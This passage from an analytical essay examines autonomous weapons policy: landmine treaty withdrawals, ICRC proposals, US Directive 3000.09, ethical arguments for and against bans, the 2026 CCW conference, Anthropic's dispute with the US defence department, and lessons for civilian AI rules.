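The Claymore also shows how hard it is to police a weapon that has two modes. Manufacturers often pack it with both a command trigger and a victim-activated one, according to Landmine Monitor's *Claymore-Type and OZM-72 Command-Detonated Mines* (2006), which urges governments to remove the victim-activated one permanently. An inspector can check whether an army has destroyed its tripwire fuses. But if a drone's second mode is a software setting, an army can delete it before the inspection and reinstall it afterward.

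### Withdrawals from the mine treaty

For a long time the treaty looked durable. Landmine Monitor (2023) had recorded only two members breaking the ban on use: Yemen in 2011–2012 and Ukraine in 2022. The ICRC credits the treaty with greatly reducing the number of mine victims.

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines widely in Ukraine. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine couldn't do the same, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension. The United States, which also never joined,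 has dropped its own limits on anti-personnel mines.

More than 160 countries remain in the treaty, but a government that has no use for the weapon gives up very little by accepting a ban. The five that left were among the members with most reason to expect an invasion, and they left when staying required a real sacrifice. They did leave openly and gave the required six months' notice, which suggests that they took the obligation seriously while it lasted.

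A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure. The ICRC points out that the most successful prohibitions, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had fielded the weapon. Governments would have had to act some years ago to ban autonomous weapons that early.

### Proposals for a ban, and the American alternative

The ICRC, much like the US military, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. That person doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone with one of the guidance modules sold in Ukraine doesn't meet this definition, because its pilot has chosen the target.

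Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, including many that keep learning after activation. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the targets, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of force. Armies could use them only where no civilians are present, and only if a person can supervise them and switch them off in time.

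The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements. With an autonomous weapon, they can do so only before activating it, so a commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. This is manageable for a warship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles for ten minutes in open sea, but close to impossible for a drone that spends a week looking for lorries to strike in a city, because a lorry that carries shells one day may carry flour the next.

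Militaries already work within many of these limits. Most autonomous weapons in use today attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC fears that the limits are loosening as militaries add AI to their targeting and develop swarms.

Campaigners mostly want the same things as the ICRC. The coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the ICRC's proposals for both prohibitions and for rules to ensure human control. Campaigners usually demand "meaningful human control", a phrase meant to exclude an operator who approves targets without the time or information to judge them. The phrase addresses the right problem, but a treaty would have to define it, or governments could claim that pressing almost any button counts as meaningful control. The tests described earlier, of a supervisor's information, time and authority, would be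 a reasonable start.

The United States has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. When the department reissued the directive in January 2023, an official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

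The directive creates something closer to a licence. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against incoming objects. The directive doesn't apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons, so it would not cover an AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid.

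Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities in the older directive. American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons. That flexibility makes sense for a ship's missile defences, because a missile could sink the ship while the crew waited for approval. But the officials who decide what is appropriate work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and an outsider has no way to show that they were wrong.

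### The case that machines would be more careful

Some people object to a ban because they expect autonomous weapons to save civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, set out the argument in "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010). He argued that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It also doesn't get angry, as a soldier might when a friend dies, and it could record what the soldiers around it do. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the war in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

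Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, which seems fair. But his robot was mostly a proposal, and he supported a moratorium until somebody could show that such machines performed better than people. The argument also depends on armies programming robots to be cautious. A government that wanted to terrorise a town could program them to shoot everyone, and they would carry out an order that soldiers might refuse.

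Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the laws of war, argues in "Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law" (2013) that a weapon isn't unlawful merely because it is autonomous. He says that even one that can't tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful to use against tanks in a desert with no civilians. He adds that if an autonomous weapon would cause less civilian harm than the alternatives, the duty to take feasible precautions could require a commander to use it.

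The ICRC argues that the same duty may instead require a commander to use a weapon that lets somebody call off the strike, for example when a school bus appears, if one is available. Both positions can be right, depending on the circumstances. The disagreement is about whether commanders can be trusted to compare the weapons honestly in each case, and the history of landmine restrictions gives some reason to doubt that they can.

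### Four arguments against letting machines kill

**Dignity.** Many opponents think it is wrong for a machine to choose a person to kill, however accurately it chooses. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called this a moral line that should not be crossed (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). On this view, someone who kills should at least recognise that the target is a human being, and a sensor does not do this when it compares heat and shape with a stored profile.

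Being killed by an autonomous weapon isn't obviously less dignified than other deaths in war. An artillery crew firing at coordinates twenty kilometres away never sees the people it kills. A villager might also prefer a machine that kills one bystander to a frightened patrol that kills five. The artillery crew's commander, though, chose that target on that day and could have decided not to. That difference is real, but people will disagree about how many lives it is worth. Better engineering would not settle the matter, because the objection is to autonomy itself. The objection applies only to weapons aimed at people, so it is no reason to forbid a machine to shoot down a missile.

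**Distinguishing soldiers from civilians.** This argument depends far more on how well the machine works and where it operates. In an invented example, a town holds 980 civilians and 20 fighters, and a drone recognises 95% of the fighters but mistakes 5% of the civilians for fighters. It would pick out 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so 72% of its targets would be civilians. In a desert camp with the same 20 fighters and two civilians, it would pick out 19 fighters and an average of 0.1 civilians.

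The example shows why the ICRC wants to limit where these weapons operate. It is not a reason to prefer people to machines, because a soldier with the same error rates would do just as badly in the town. If the drone misidentified only 0.1% of civilians, it would pick out about one civilian in the town, and much of the objection would disappear.

Some of the need for human control would remain even if weapons could recognize targets well, because the law often requires more than recognition. A fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a gesture of surrender may look much like reaching for a gun. Better sensors would help a machine tell the two apart, but they would not help it decide whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive relative to the military gain. That is partly a question of value, and a machine can only apply an answer that somebody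 gave it beforehand.

**Accountability.** Robert Sparrow argued, as described earlier, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths such a weapon causes. The ICRC holds that a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains responsible for the attack. This position holds up if the commander could predict what the weapon would do. If not, the commander may be guilty of recklessness in launching it, but a court would struggle to convict them of intending a massacre they did not expect. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, for much the same reason that hacking offences do.

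More predictable weapons would therefore solve much of this problem, and making it a crime to activate an unpredictable one would solve more of it. In the remaining cases, people would die without anyone having committed a crime, as can happen when a guided missile's fin breaks in flight, but armies don't usually give up missiles because of such accidents.

**Speed of escalation.** In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported the warning as a false alarm. A machine designed to respond immediately to a reported attack would not have given him time to think.

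Two machines can also cause a crisis when neither is faulty. If one country's drones treat a close approach as an attack, and another's treat a warning shot as one, both can follow their instructions correctly and still start a battle within seconds. Making each drone more reliable doesn't help, because the problem is that they react to each other without a pause. The joint appeal adds that autonomous weapons may make war seem less risky for a country's own forces, and so easier to start.

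Speed is also the best reason to have some of these weapons, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But defensive systems can make fatal mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. Human approval was a very weak check because the crew had so little time.

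| Argument | Would a perfectly reliable machine answer it? | Rule it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | No | A ban on targeting people |
| Distinguishing soldiers from civilians | Mostly, but not the judgements of value | Limits on targets, place and time, until tests show better performance |
| Accountability | Largely, if "reliable" includes predictable | A ban on unpredictable weapons and a named responsible commander |
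| Speed of escalation | No | A human decision before any attack that could start or widen a war |

A government that accepts only the arguments about reliability should want a rule it can relax as machines improve, while one that accepts the argument from dignity should want a permanent ban on letting machines target people. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from people who object on grounds of dignity but argue from current error rates, which may fall as machines improve.

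### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

Before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, a Peruvian diplomat proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations on an "instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). An instrument need not be binding, so the vote doesn't show that 163 countries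 wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the legal news service JURIST. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments wrote those laws before machines could select targets.

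Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened from a "protocol" to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

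The conference adopted a mandate for a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is complete, and they did not commit to including any ban. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" and noted that consensus had ruled out a treaty mandate. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

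Thöni's description is hard to accept without qualification, because the United States and Russia can each block the outcome in 2028 as they did in 2026. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines in 1997 after its rules had disappointed them. They could write a strong text quickly that way, but the countries building the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. The Baltic withdrawals suggest that some members would also leave once a hostile neighbour had the weapons and they did not.

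### Anthropic and the US defence department

While diplomats argued over a treaty, the American company Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. It had been supplying its Claude models, including on classified networks, to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms excluded using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

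In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

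Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the company's AI models run fully autonomous weapons, mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might prove important for national defence and offered to help with research to improve them. By his reasoning, the restriction should end if the models become reliable enough.

The department replied that it had no plans to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that the law and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. It didn't want a supplier to be able to object in the middle of an operation. This is a serious argument, because few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose which wars its missiles are used in, and a company's managers aren't accountable to voters.

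However, a supplier may know better than its customer where its product fails, and engineers routinely refuse to certify a part for conditions it can't withstand. Permitting "any lawful use" also permits fully autonomous weapons when no law forbids them. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite on its own. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's announcement. The wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, so that limit could change if the policy does.

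Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another statute and scheduled arguments for May. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but able to work with other agencies while the lawsuits continued. The cases concerned the government's power to punish a supplier, and neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill, so the lawsuits are a poor substitute for legislation on autonomous weapons.

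### What carries over to civilian products

The most useful idea for civilian rules is the ICRC's requirement that a commander approve every possible strike in advance. For the security-testing program, the equivalent is the list of permitted servers discussed earlier. Likewise, a farmer could release the weeding drone, which chooses its own targets, only for two hours and in a fenced field with nobody inside. The limits are too wide if they allow any action the user would object to.

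Several other parts of the weapons rules need little change. Drafters could require a machine to stop or ask when it reaches the limits of its task, to shut itself down if it loses contact, and to undergo a new review when an update changes how it selects targets. They could also follow the mine treaty, which bans one way of triggering a weapon but not the explosive itself. A similar law might forbid software to delete another company's data without a person's approval, but still allow it to search for weaknesses. A court could apply a rule this narrow, although the law would need a reliable way to test whether the approval was genuine.

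The case for a ban on targeting people doesn't apply as easily to civilian products. Killing is sometimes lawful in war, so someone has to decide whether a machine may make that choice. A civilian product has no lawful human targets, and criminal law already forbids using it to attack people. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian has failed at its task, unlike a weapon that kills a soldier. The argument from dignity therefore gives little reason to ban driverless cars, and a ban would also give up any lives they save.

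Civilian rules are also easier to keep and enforce. Poland left the mine treaty because Russia had mines, but a country that requires human approval for a dangerous step in crop-spraying doesn't become defenceless if its neighbour doesn't, though its farmers may face higher costs. Its government can also inspect, fine and sue people who ignore the rule, which no one can reliably do to a major military power.

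Computer security lies between the two, because defenders face opponents who move at machine speed. The American exemption for defending bases suggests a compromise. Software could block an intruder on its owner's network without waiting for approval, just as a ship's gun can fire at an incoming missile without it. A person would have to decide whether to break into the computer that the attack seems to come from, since that computer may belong to a hospital whose password the attacker stole.
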